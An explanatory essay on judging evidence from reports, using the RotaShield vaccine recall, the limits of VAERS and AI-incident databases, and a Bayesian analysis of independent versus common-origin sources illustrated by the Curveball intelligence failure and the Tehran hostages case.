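The FDA licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, on 31 August 1998. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In earlier trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 controls had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into another. The difference was not statistically significant, but the vaccine's label mentioned the condition and asked doctors to report cases to VAERS.

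VAERS received 10 reports of intussusception after RotaShield between December 1998 and 2 June 1999, compared with 4 after all other vaccines in the previous eight years, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (2004). By 7 July it had received 15, and CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published that month, reported that X-ray or similar imaging had confirmed them all. Eight infants needed surgery, and one of them lost part of the bowel, but all recovered. Thirteen had fallen ill after their first dose, and 12 within a week of a dose.

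CDC then estimated how many cases would occur by coincidence. Before the vaccine, New York hospitals admitted about 51 of every 100,000 infants with intussusception each year. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses of RotaShield, and counting one week after each dose gives roughly 29,000 years of infant life. CDC estimated that 14 to 16 cases would occur in that time without the vaccine, compared with the 12 in VAERS.

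The reported count was therefore no higher than expected. CDC took it seriously because VAERS misses cases, so the true number could have been well above 12. The reported cases also clustered in the days after a first dose. This suggested that they were not coincidental, though less strongly than it seems, because doctors are more likely to report an illness that begins soon after a vaccination.

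Data from two other sources also suggested a higher risk. At Kaiser Permanente, a healthcare provider in northern California, infants vaccinated in the previous week had intussusception at a rate of 314 per 100,000 infant-years, compared with 45 among those never vaccinated. Minnesota's rate for the week after a dose was 292. But the number of cases was tiny, and after adjustment for age, the Kaiser data were compatible with anything from a slightly lower risk to one 50 times higher. CDC acknowledged that the evidence was inconclusive, and on 16 July it recommended postponing the vaccine until November. More data would arrive within months, and the rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country.

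Reports rose sharply after the suspension. By the end of 1999, VAERS had received 112 reports of infants who had fallen ill before mid-August, although no cases occurred among infants vaccinated after 16 July. A plot of reports by arrival date would show a surge just as vaccination stopped. The late reports were mostly sound, since investigators confirmed 98 of the 112 cases through medical records or the child's doctor. Publicity had brought in true reports that doctors had not sent earlier. Zanardi and colleagues, in *Intussusception among recipients of rotavirus vaccine* (2001), counted 60 confirmed cases within a week of a dose, compared with the 7 to 16 expected by chance.

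The controlled studies did not depend on anyone choosing to report. Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001), in *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, searched medical and radiology records in 19 states and found 429 infants with intussusception. They compared these infants with 1,763 healthy infants of the same age, born at the same hospitals, and checked every infant's vaccinations with the providers. Of the infants with intussusception, 17.2% had received RotaShield, against 12.8% of the others. This gap is modest, but the extra risk was concentrated between 3 and 14 days after a first dose, when the odds of intussusception were about 22 times higher than without the vaccine (95% confidence interval 9.6 to 48.9).

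A second study followed 463,277 children in managed care organisations, 56,253 of them vaccinated, and found that the risk was 30 times higher 3 to 7 days after a first dose. CDC used the two studies to estimate that there was one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants. On 22 October 1999, CDC's vaccine advisory committee withdrew its recommendation, and the manufacturer took RotaShield off the market.

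*Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) matched the cases in VAERS with those in the two studies and estimated that VAERS had received 47% of them. Officials could calculate this only because they had also found cases without relying on VAERS.

RotaShield was a favourable test for such a system because the injury was distinctive, usually appeared within days, and occurred at a rate of about 1 in 10,000. CDC points out that paralysis from the oral polio vaccine occurred about once in a million doses, and that conditions with a delayed or gradual onset are much harder to assess.

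### When people read the count as a toll

During and after the COVID-19 pandemic, campaigners treated VAERS counts as the number of people vaccines had injured or killed. In *Makary Hiding Deaths in new FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System* (2026), for example, Pain refers to an analysis of VAERS data as showing "how many people died just from the Covid19 Jabs", which the data can't show.

Suppose a health service gives one dose each to 10 million older people, 3% of whom would die in any given year. About 5,800 of them will die within a week of their dose even if the vaccine is harmless. If doctors reported all those deaths, the database would contain 5,800 accurate reports of deaths after vaccination, none of them caused by the vaccine. If the vaccine killed another 20 people, nobody could tell from the total. A raw tally of deaths omits both steps that CDC took with RotaShield, which were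 to compare the reports with the number expected by coincidence and then look for unreported cases.

In The Defender's *FDA Unveils New Vaccine Injury Tracking System* (2026), Christopher Dreisbach of React19, an advocacy group for people who believe vaccines injured them, says that officials ask people to trust VAERS and then discount it when it raises questions. He is right that the limits of VAERS are no reason to ignore it. A weak count can still justify a proper study, as it did in 1999. Surveillance during the pandemic also found real harms. In KSL's *RFK Jr. tasks researchers with studying vaccine injuries* (2026), the vaccine scientist Peter Hotez cites heart inflammation in about 1 in 20,000 young men who received mRNA vaccines, and blood clots in about 1 in 500,000 people who received the Johnson & Johnson vaccine.

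### Counting AI incidents

Researchers, journalists and insurers now count harms from AI in much the same way, but they have less to check the counts against. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, nearly all of them news articles, and editors decide whether each describes an incident. They accept alleged harms and near misses without having to establish that they happened. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that uses software to find and group incidents in the news. Both rely mostly on whatever fact-checking the original journalist did.

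Classification also introduces error. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) warns that people with their own biases and abilities review and classify incidents by hand, and it identifies three listed cases that may or may not be AI incidents, depending on the definition.

Consumer complaint files start from the customer's own account. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which keeps the best-known American file, has traditionally published a complaint once the company confirmed that the person was a customer, or after 15 days, without verifying all the facts alleged. Confirming that someone is a customer doesn't show that the company did anything wrong. A complaint about a bank's chatbot would also normally appear under the bank's name, even if another company built the model.

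*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that a harm has to pass before it enters a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. Small differences at each filter multiply. If one kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each filter, 53% of cases will reach the database. With a 70% chance at each, only 12% will. The first kind would look more than four times as common as the second even if both were equally frequent.

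The harms that get reported tend to be sudden, dramatic and obviously due to AI, such as a fatal crash of a self-driving car. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents that involved children, used the OECD monitor, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, which all draw mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports. None of the incidents includes a child's own account. According to the study, slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anybody can report. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) adds that people who use AI at work or university without permission have good reason to hide it, so such use may be widespread but rarely appear in reports.

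Counts of reported incidents can't show on their own whether AI is becoming more harmful. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tries to build an incident index for insurers, notes that public interest in AI brings in more reports as usage grows, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. The paper suggests that the second effect is much larger, but has no measurement of either. In aviation, news coverage per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while accidents became rarer, so trends in coverage can be a misleading guide to trends in harm. Even a perfect count would need to be divided by use. If incidents double while use triples, the rate per use falls by a third.

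Comparisons between companies are even weaker. In the version of the AI Incident Database that *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* examined, Tesla deployed the systems involved in 39 incidents and Cruise those in 12. Tesla had millions of cars on the road and Cruise ran a few hundred robotaxis, so these counts cannot show whose cars were safer. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. The study cautions that media coverage over-represents large, English-speaking AI companies. OpenAI also has a huge number of users, and a journalist's story about a chatbot will attract more readers if the chatbot is ChatGPT.

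The number of articles attached to an incident doesn't measure its importance either. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that a single prolific volunteer often submits many of the articles about an incident. One such volunteer said they stopped when they ran out of time or when new articles had nothing to add.

Companies' own figures have a different bias. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that the numbers of banned accounts and of reports to child protection bodies partly reflect how much a company spends on detection. A developer that looks harder for abuse will find more of it, so a ranking by these numbers could put the most careful company at the bottom. OpenAI may also receive several notices from users about the same incident.

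An AI incident count can still suggest where to look, as the first RotaShield reports did. A cluster of similar accounts about one model would be a good reason to search for more cases. That search would need a source that includes people who never complained, as the hospital records did in 1999. For a chatbot, the source could be a random sample of conversations, along with the total number from which it was drawn, and normally only the developer has those.

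## When agreement between reports counts as evidence

Suppose a regulator suspects that a firm has been backdating its records of advice to customers. Based on what it has found at similar firms, it puts the probability at 5%. It then asks three former advisers whether the firm backdated records. Each adviser has an 80% chance of saying yes if the firm did, and a 20% chance if it did not. All three say yes.

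One yes has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. If the regulator can multiply the three ratios, the joint ratio is 64, which raises the odds from 1:19 to 64:19, a probability of about 77%. But two of the advisers may never have seen the records and may only be repeating what the third told them. The three answers would then count as one report, with a ratio of 4, and the probability would be about 17%.

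### When likelihood ratios multiply

For two reports, E1 and E2, independence means that two equations hold, one if the claim is true and one if it is false:

P(E2 | claim true, E1) = P(E2 | claim true)

P(E2 | claim false, E1) = P(E2 | claim false)

The multiplication rule follows from these. If the claim is true, the probability of getting both reports is the probability of E1 times the probability of E2 given E1. Independence means that we can ignore the "given E1" and multiply the two separate probabilities. The same is true if the claim is false. Dividing one product by the other gives

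joint likelihood ratio = ratio of E1 × ratio of E2

If the reports are not independent, the second ratio has to be calculated given the first report. An adviser who copies a colleague is certain to say yes after the colleague does, whether or not the firm backdated anything, so the copied answer has a ratio of 1. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, credits the philosopher Alvin Goldman with a proof that witnesses who copy add no evidence. Multiplying the separate ratios of dependent reports gives the right answer only when the dependence happens to change both probabilities in the same proportion.

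Independent reports can still be correlated. Before either adviser answers, the chance that the second will say yes is 23%. Once the first has said yes, that chance rises to 30%, even if the two have never met, because the claim is now more likely to be true. Olsson warns against confusing this kind of connection, which any two competent witnesses will have, with the kind that weakens their agreement as evidence.

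Sources can lose their independence without talking to each other. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, imagine a murder case in which one witness reports that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and another that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together well, but if all three witnesses saw only the jacket, and two of them guessed the rest from it, the police have evidence only of the jacket. This kind of dependence is harder to notice than copying because the three statements look different.

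The calculation also assumes that the regulator counts everyone it asked. If it had asked 15 former advisers and recorded only the three who said yes, it would have found what it should expect from an innocent firm, since 20% of 15 is 3.

### When the sources may share an origin

A regulator often can't tell whether its sources are independent. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that all the advisers are repeating what one former colleague told them, and a 70% chance that they are independent. The colleague is as reliable as any of the advisers. If they share an origin, the chance that they all say yes is the chance that the colleague did, however many advisers there are. If they are independent, the chance shrinks with each extra adviser. For n advisers:

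P(all say yes | claim true) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8ⁿ

P(all say yes | claim false) = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2ⁿ

With three advisers, these are 0.598 and 0.0656, and dividing them gives a joint ratio of 9.1. The table compares this case with one where the advisers are certainly independent, starting from 5% in both.

| Advisers, all saying yes | Ratio if independent | Probability of the claim | Ratio with a 30% chance of a common origin | Probability of the claim |
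|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 17% | 4 | 17% |
| 2 | 16 | 46% | 7.8 | 29% |
| 3 | 64 | 77% | 9.1 | 32% |
| 4 | 256 | 93% | 8.6 | 31% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 98% | 7.8 | 29% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | over 99.9% | 5.3 | 22% |

If the advisers' reports may share an origin, the ratio never exceeds 9.1. When the claim is false, five advisers reporting independently would almost never all say yes, but there is a 6% chance that they all relied on the same colleague and the colleague was wrong. Adding more advisers does not reduce that 6%.

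The ratio falls after the third adviser because a long run of yeses suggests that the advisers are copying. Even when the claim is true, an independent adviser says no 20% of the time, so a long run of yeses is less likely from independent advisers than from advisers who share an origin and always agree. The regulator should become more confident that the advisers are copying as the yeses accumulate. The probability of copying starts at 30%, and reaches 75% after three yeses and 86% after five. With enough advisers, the regulator is almost certain that it is hearing one colleague's story, so the ratio falls towards 4, the ratio for a single story.

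The fourth answer shows how agreement can count against a claim. If the claim is false and three advisers have already said yes, they are very probably copying, so the fourth has a 93% chance of saying yes too. If the claim is true, they may well be answering independently, which lowers the chance of a fourth yes to 88%. The fourth yes is therefore slightly more likely if the claim is false, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.94.

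The regulator would have had a stronger case if the fourth adviser had said no. In this example, advisers who share an origin never disagree, so one no would show that all four are independent. Three yeses and one no would then give a combined ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4, or 16, and the claim would have a probability of 46%, compared with 31% for four yeses. In practice, a no is weaker evidence of independence, because some of the sources may be copying while others are not. If the three advisers who said yes share an origin and the dissenter does not, the ratios of 4 and ¼ cancel out and the probability returns to 5%.

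Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police identity parades, where a witness tries to pick out the culprit from a line of people. Using experimental results, they assumed that a witness would identify a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time, which makes an identification about four times as likely when the suspect is guilty. They also assumed that a parade is occasionally biased, for example because the suspect stands out, and that 90% of witnesses at a biased parade pick the suspect, guilty or not.

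If 1% of identity parades are biased and the prior probability of guilt is 50%, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94%, with three unanimous witnesses. If only one parade in 10,000 is biased, the peak comes at five witnesses, and ten who agree are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues think that their bias rates of 1% and below are probably too optimistic. They also assume that a biased parade is biased for every witness, although the police might run it properly for some of them.

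Witnesses at a biased parade pick the suspect regardless of guilt, so as unanimous identifications accumulate, the probability of guilt falls back to the prior of 50%. Reports with a common origin, however, are never weaker evidence than the one report they copy. In the regulator's case, the colleague behind the shared story knows something, so the likelihood ratio falls back only to 4 and the probability to 17%.

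Gunn and colleagues suggest that people understood long ago that unanimous agreement can be weak evidence. Under ancient Jewish law, the Sanhedrin tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges and had to acquit a defendant if all of them found him guilty. In Gunn and colleagues' identity parade model, 23 unanimous witnesses would leave the probability of guilt barely above 50%. But the passage of the Talmud they quote gives a procedural reason for the rule: the court must postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. The probabilistic argument fits the rule but may not be why the court had it.

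A regulator can usually learn more by checking whether its advisers' reports have a common origin than by consulting more advisers. If checking reduced the chance of a common origin from 30% to 1%, five yeses would have a likelihood ratio of about 143 instead of 7.8, and the claim would be 88% likely to be true instead of 29%.

### Agreement on an unlikely detail

Now suppose the firm has 20 branches, and each adviser who says yes also names the branch where the backdating happened. Assume that anyone who makes up the allegation, or gets it wrong, picks a branch at random. Like the exact bonus figure in the earlier complaint, the branch the first adviser names adds no evidence, so the ratio stays at 4.

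The second adviser's choice of branch can add a lot of evidence. Two people who independently pick one of k equally likely details will match with a probability of 1/k, so with 20 branches, two false reports will name the same one only 5% of the time. Suppose that true reporters each have a 90% chance of naming the right branch, and otherwise name one of the others at random. They will match about 81% of the time, so a match is about 16 times as likely between true reports as between false ones. Two yeses without details have a likelihood ratio of 16, and two that name the same branch have a ratio of about 259, which raises the probability of the claim from 46% to 93%.

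If the advisers name different branches, the two yeses have a joint ratio of only 3.2, which is lower than the ratio for a single yes. The regulator shouldn't count them as two reports of backdating and treat the disagreement about the branch as minor.

The figure of 1/k applies only when false reporters are equally likely to choose any of the details. If half of the people who invented such a story would place it at head office, two of them would both say head office a quarter of the time. Two reports that a harmful meeting took place "on a Monday morning" are also weak evidence for each other. A match on a small branch that few people have heard of is much better evidence.

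When two reports match on an unlikely detail, coincidence is a poor explanation, but copying would produce the same match. If there is again a 30% chance that the two advisers' reports share a source, naming the same branch raises their joint ratio only from 7.8 to 9.8. The match is almost no help in deciding whether two people know about the backdating or one person told both advisers, even though hearing the same obscure branch twice might make the regulator feel much more confident.

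### Whether agreement can create evidence from nothing

Philosophers have used the example of agreeing witnesses to argue about whether people are justified in trusting their memories and beliefs because these fit together. C. I. Lewis made the argument in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), using witnesses who are each fairly unreliable but independently tell the same story. If they were not telling the truth, each could have told any of a huge number of stories, so they would be very unlikely to choose the same one. Their agreement can therefore make the story highly probable.

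The argument requires the witnesses to be independent. Otherwise, as Lewis remarked, unreliable people could make a story more credible by agreeing on it beforehand. Each report must also have some weight of its own, however slight, which means its likelihood ratio must be above 1.

Laurence BonJour (1985) accepted that the witnesses must be independent but rejected the second requirement. He thought that if independent witnesses agreed closely enough, truth-telling would be the only available explanation, even if their individual reports had no credibility. A monitor might be tempted to reason the same way when ten sources it knows nothing about tell the same story.

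Michael Huemer in 1997, and then Olsson with a more general proof, showed that the standard definition of independence rules this out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out the dispute as three statements:

1. The reports are independent, given the truth or falsity of the claim.
2. Neither report on its own changes the probability of the claim.
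3. The two reports together raise the probability of the claim.

BonJour needs all three, but if the first two are true, the third must be false. When the witnesses say the same thing, this follows because a report that leaves the probability unchanged has a ratio of 1, and multiplying such ratios together still gives 1. Olsson proved that the same holds when the witnesses report different facts that support each other.

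BonJour's mistake is easier to see with the 20 branches. Suppose two people know nothing about the firm and each name a branch at random. The chance that both name the Leeds branch is 1 in 400 whether or not the backdating happened there, so their agreement, though surprising, is no evidence that it did. BonJour's idea seems plausible because we rarely think witnesses are completely useless. If there is even a small chance that they know something, their reports have ratios above 1 and Lewis's argument applies.

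Lewis's own definition of independence was too weak for this, because it covered only the case where the claim is false. Suppose two sources each say yes half the time, whether or not the claim is true. When it is false, they answer independently, so both say yes 25% of the time. When it is true, they always give the same answer, so both say yes 50% of the time. Each yes alone has a ratio of 1, but together they have a ratio of 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that BonJour's three statements can all be true under Lewis's definition. But it is hard to think of complainants who would behave like this.

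A listener also needs to know how credible each report is. Lewis thought it was enough to know that each had some credibility, but Olsson objects that the final probability depends on the amount. Ten independent reports with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each raise the probability of a claim from 5% to 75%. Ten with a ratio of 1.1 raise it only to 12%. Someone who knew only that the ratios were above 1 could not tell whether the claim was now probable.

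### Whether a more coherent story is more likely to be true

Investigators also compare differing stories and tend to prefer the one whose parts fit together better. Philosophers call this fit coherence and have asked whether a more coherent set of reports is always more likely to be true.

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that claims are not more likely to be true just because they fit together better. They imagined a detective with strong evidence against a suspect and one credible witness who saw him two hundred miles away. The detective then learns that the suspect has an identical twin. The story now fits together better, but it contains an extra claim, and a longer list of claims is less likely to be entirely true. Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson replied that this argument ignores the fact that the claims were reported. A monitor should ask how probable the claims are given that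 somebody has reported them, and a longer story can then be more probable than a shorter one.

A coherent story from unreliable witnesses may well be less probable than a disjointed one from reliable witnesses. To isolate the effect of coherence, philosophers compare stories from independent, equally reliable sources whose reports each provide some evidence. Two "impossibility results" show that even under these favourable conditions, greater coherence doesn't guarantee a higher probability of truth.

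Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, start from four plausible principles:

- **Separability.** The more coherent a set of reports is, the more confident we should be that they are all true, other things being equal.
- **Holism.** Coherence applies to sets of reports of any size.
- **Ordering.** For any two sets, one is more coherent than the other or they are equally coherent.
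- **Probabilism.** The coherence of a set depends only on the probabilities of the claims in it, alone and in combination.

They show that the four cannot all be true. The proof compares two sets of three reports. Before anyone reports anything, both sets have a 5% chance of being entirely true, but they differ in how they are likely to be wrong:

| Before the reports | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
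| All three claims true | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| **Probability that all are true after the reports** | | |
| Each report has a ratio of 2 | 17% | 15% |
| Each report has a ratio of 10 | 61% | 65% |

With strong sources, B is more likely to be true than A. Strong sources rarely make two mistakes, so the main danger is that exactly one claim is false, which is more likely in A. With weak sources, A is more likely to be true, because weak sources often make two mistakes and B had a 70% chance of containing exactly two false claims. If someone judges A to be more coherent, then with strong sources the more coherent set is less likely to be true. Judging B to be more coherent, or the sets to be equally coherent, leads to a similar failure with other choices of source. The sources are equally reliable for both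 sets in each comparison, so a difference in reliability can't explain these failures.

Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, needs only two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. Each witness is either completely reliable or just guessing, and the regulator doesn't know which. A guesser makes the claim with a probability equal to its prior, so guessers rarely make unlikely claims. If h is the prior probability of the claim and r is the chance that a witness is reliable, the probability after both reports is

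(h + r(1 − h))² ÷ (h + r²(1 − h))

Some examples show how the formula behaves:

| Prior probability of the claim | After two reports, if r = 0.2 | After two reports, if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 90% |
| 10% | 58% | 93% |
| 1% | 87% | 99% |

An unlikely claim starts with a lower probability, but two guessers are also less likely to agree on it, as with the obscure branch. Which effect is stronger depends on r. After two reports agree, a claim that started at 10% is less probable than one that started at 50% if r is 0.2, but more probable if r is 0.5.

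When two reports make the same claim, the only feature of the claim that can affect their coherence score is its prior probability. Tomoji Shogenji's measure, for example, divides the chance that all the claims are true by what that chance would be if the claims were unrelated. It gives two reports of a 10% claim a score of 10, and two reports of a 50% claim a score of 2. But when r is 0.2, the pair with the higher score is less likely to be true. A measure that scored the 50% claim higher would give the less likely pair the higher score when r is 0.5. Olsson proves that every measure that gives such pairs different scores ranks them wrongly for some value of r.

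A measure can escape this proof by giving every perfect agreement the same score. One such measure divides the chance that all the claims are true by the chance that at least one is. Olsson had already found a different problem with it. Suppose two people report that a die landed on one, while in another case 99 people report the same and a hundredth reports that it landed on one or two. The measure gives the pair a higher score because they agree perfectly, but the hundred people are more convincing.

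### Replies to the impossibility results

Huemer published the first proof against BonJour but later decided that the proof was mistaken. He now rejects the standard definitions of both independence and worthless reports, and has shown that under different definitions, combining worthless reports can raise the probability of a claim, though not that it must. William Roche has argued that BonJour meant a report with no credibility to be one that leaves the claim's probability at 50%. But if the probability started at 5%, a report that raised it to 50% would have a likelihood ratio of 19, and few investigators would call that report worthless.

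Other critics question what it means to keep everything else equal. Meijs and Douven (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, discuss several ways a defender of coherence might avoid both results. If we hold more things fixed when we compare two stories, there are fewer counterexamples. But Stefan Schubert has pointed out that if we hold enough fixed, coherence will lead to truth by definition.

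Bovens and Hartmann would give up Ordering because they think some pairs of stories cannot be ranked by coherence. In their theory, one story counts as more coherent than another only if it does better at every level of source reliability, so neither A nor B is more coherent than the other. This keeps the link between coherence and truth for the pairs that can be compared, but it does not help a monitor with the others.

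Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, tests the results in a model by Paul Thagard that scores how well claims explain each other, without using Bayesian probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Poston concludes that the proof against BonJour depends on the probabilistic framework and does not carry over to Thagard's. But Thagard's theory also gives observations some acceptability of their own, so it does not clearly support stories made only of worthless reports. The original proof would still apply to a regulator who has to explain a finding in terms of probability.

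Evidence also suggests that coherence is a useful rule of thumb. Staffan Angere ran computer simulations and found that, on almost all the established measures, higher coherence usually went with higher probability. Olsson and Schubert showed that in a typical case of agreeing witnesses, greater coherence on some measures raises the probability that the sources are reliable, although Schubert later proved that no measure guarantees this.

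The multiplication rule still holds. If another independent source supports the same claim with a ratio above 1, the claim becomes more probable. The impossibility results concern attempts to judge stories by their content alone. A regulator comparing a tidy case file with one full of loose ends cannot conclude that the tidy one is more likely to be true until it has assessed how reliable the sources are and whether they are independent.

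Lydia McGrew's response to the results is probably the most useful for monitors. She suggests asking whether the reports together support a particular hypothesis, which need not be that every claim in them is true. Suppose the regulator wants to know whether the firm backdated its records. One adviser says that staff changed the dates on meeting notes, and another says that a manager kept a stock of signed, undated forms. These are different details, and the regulator may never establish either. But it can still multiply the two accounts' likelihood ratios for backdating if the accounts are independent and each is more likely from a firm that backdated records than from one that did not.

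## How to tell whether reports are independent

A regulator can rarely prove that two advisers' accounts are independent, but it can look for ways one adviser might have influenced the other, or someone else might have influenced both. Each possibility it rules out makes it less likely that the accounts came from the same source.

### Six things to check

The most useful question to ask a source is how she knows. An adviser who reports backdating may have changed the dates herself, watched a colleague do it, or heard about it from someone else. If she heard about it, the regulator should ask who told her, then put the same question to that person, and continue until it finds someone who saw the records. Five accounts that trace back to one observer count as one. If the trail ends with a colleague nobody can name, the regulator can't rule out that other accounts came from the same person.

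Shared mistakes are much better evidence of copying than shared correct details. Suppose there is a 30% chance that one of two advisers got the whole story from the other. Suppose also that an adviser has a 90% chance of remembering the date of a meeting correctly, and that two advisers who independently get it wrong will choose the same wrong date a quarter of the time.

| What the two advisers give | Chance if one copied | Chance if independent | Chance of copying, given this result |
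|---|---|---|---|
| The correct date | 90% | 81% | 32% |
| The same wrong date | 10% | 0.25% | 94% |

Agreement between two advisers on the correct date barely changes the chance of copying, because honest witnesses usually get the date right. Copying is very likely if they give the same wrong date, unless both took it from another source, such as a misprinted invitation. In that case, they share a source for the date but not necessarily for what the director said. An odd phrase in both letters should also be checked for a common source, since the director may have used it or a campaign group may have supplied a template.

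Timing can rule out some shared origins. If an adviser described the backdating in a message to a friend in March, she can't have got the story from a newspaper article in May. But an account that arrives after publicity may still be the source's own, as most of the late RotaShield reports were.

Colleagues who have spent months discussing a grievance may pick up details from each other's accounts without noticing. Contact can also be indirect, through a shared lawyer, union representative or interpreter. The regulator should ask each adviser what they knew before they talked to anyone and what they learned afterwards.

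Investigators can create agreement between reports by asking leading questions. An investigator who asks "Did the manager in Leeds tell you to change the dates?" reveals both the allegation and the branch. In the earlier example, reports from two advisers who named the same branch out of 20 had a joint likelihood ratio of about 259. If the investigator had mentioned the branch first, the match would add no evidence and the ratio would be at most 16. It would be lower if the question also encouraged advisers to say yes.

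The regulator also has to count the people who could have confirmed the story but didn't reply. Suppose it writes to 15 former advisers, and three confirm the backdating while 12 don't reply. Each adviser had a 40% chance of confirming if the firm backdated records and a 10% chance if it did not, and would otherwise stay silent. Each confirmation has a ratio of 40% ÷ 10%, or 4, and the three multiply to 64. Each silence has a ratio of 60% ÷ 90%, or two-thirds, and the 12 multiply to about 0.008. The combined ratio is about 0.49, which lowers the probability of backdating from 5% to about 2.5%. Silences can also have a common cause, and these 12 would count for much less if the firm had threatened to sue anyone who talked.

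### Curveball

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US intelligence agencies believed they had several sources for the claim that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The main one was an Iraqi engineer seeking asylum in Germany, whom the Americans called Curveball. The National Security Archive (2007), which publishes declassified records, identifies him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan and describes him as the main source on biological weapons for Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

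Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 of Curveball's reports. Three other sources supplied one report each:

| Source | Report | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| A second asylum seeker | Iraq had transportable weapons facilities | He withdrew the claim in October 2003 |
| A man linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | Iraq decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories | The Pentagon warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator but did not recall his report, and analysts were using it again by July |
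| A fourth source | Iraq had fermentation units on trucks and railway cars | Investigators found this source problematic too |

In October 2002, the agencies attributed their judgement about the laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources". There were several sources, but nearly all the information came from one man, known as Curveball. The CIA later found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress or any other organisation had directed him, so the sources may not have copied one another. Their independence wouldn't have helped much, though, because a known fabricator's report has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

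Analysts also found support for Curveball outside these reports, in intelligence that confirmed the existence and layout of places he had described. One CIA official objected that this showed only that he had been there, not that he knew of any weapons work. But satellite images also showed a wall across the route that he said the mobile laboratories took. Analysts discounted the wall, speculating that Iraq might have put it up temporarily to deceive them. They were therefore counting the images as evidence only when they matched his story.

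A CIA memorandum added that American contractors had confirmed or replicated Curveball's design for a mobile biological weapons laboratory. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reported that the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg had looked for this replica and concluded that nobody built one. Apparently there were only drawings. Even a working replica would have shown only that such laboratories were possible, not that Iraq had any. If the drawings followed Curveball's description, they were not independent evidence for it.

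Allied intelligence services judged the core of the defector's reporting reliable at a meeting in 2001, but they were all assessing the same man's story, so their agreement wasn't a second observation. The Germans refused to let the Americans question him directly. Pentagon officers translated the reports back into English, and a Senate committee found that this led to some misunderstandings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability*. Any translation error could have reached every American reader of the reports.

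The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports a later commission's finding that Curveball also affected assessments in areas where he claimed no inside knowledge. Someone who read several worrying assessments of Iraq's weapons may have counted his claims more than once.

After the invasion, coalition forces found two suspicious trailers. When interviewers showed Curveball photographs of them, he picked out parts that he said resembled those in the laboratories. But he could tell from the photographs what the interviewers hoped he would recognise. Comparing the trailers with his earlier descriptions would have been better. Inspectors eventually concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

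Investigators learned far more when they checked his story with the people who should have known about it. His former supervisors, friends and relatives said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began there. The supposed designers of the laboratories did not know who he was. Travel records showed he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at a fatal production accident. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and recalled his reporting in May.

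### Newspapers at the International Court of Justice

On 4 November 1979, militants occupied the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The United States sued Iran at the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states. Iran didn't take part, but the judges still had to satisfy themselves that the American claims were well founded. The United States had lost access to its staff, premises and files, so it relied on newspapers and broadcasts for some of the facts.

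In *United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran* (1980), the International Court of Justice accepted the American account, calling the information "wholly consistent and concordant as to the main facts and circumstances". The Court had also sent the information to Iran, which had written twice to object to the case but never denied the facts.

This agreement was good evidence mainly because the sources included Iranian and American officials, who were very unlikely to have coordinated their stories. The occupation was also a public event in a capital city, so journalists didn't all have to depend on one informant. Six released hostages also gave sworn declarations. Newspaper reports would have been much weaker evidence of how the captors treated the remaining hostages, because few journalists could have seen that for themselves. The United States acknowledged that it lacked factual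 evidence of their treatment.

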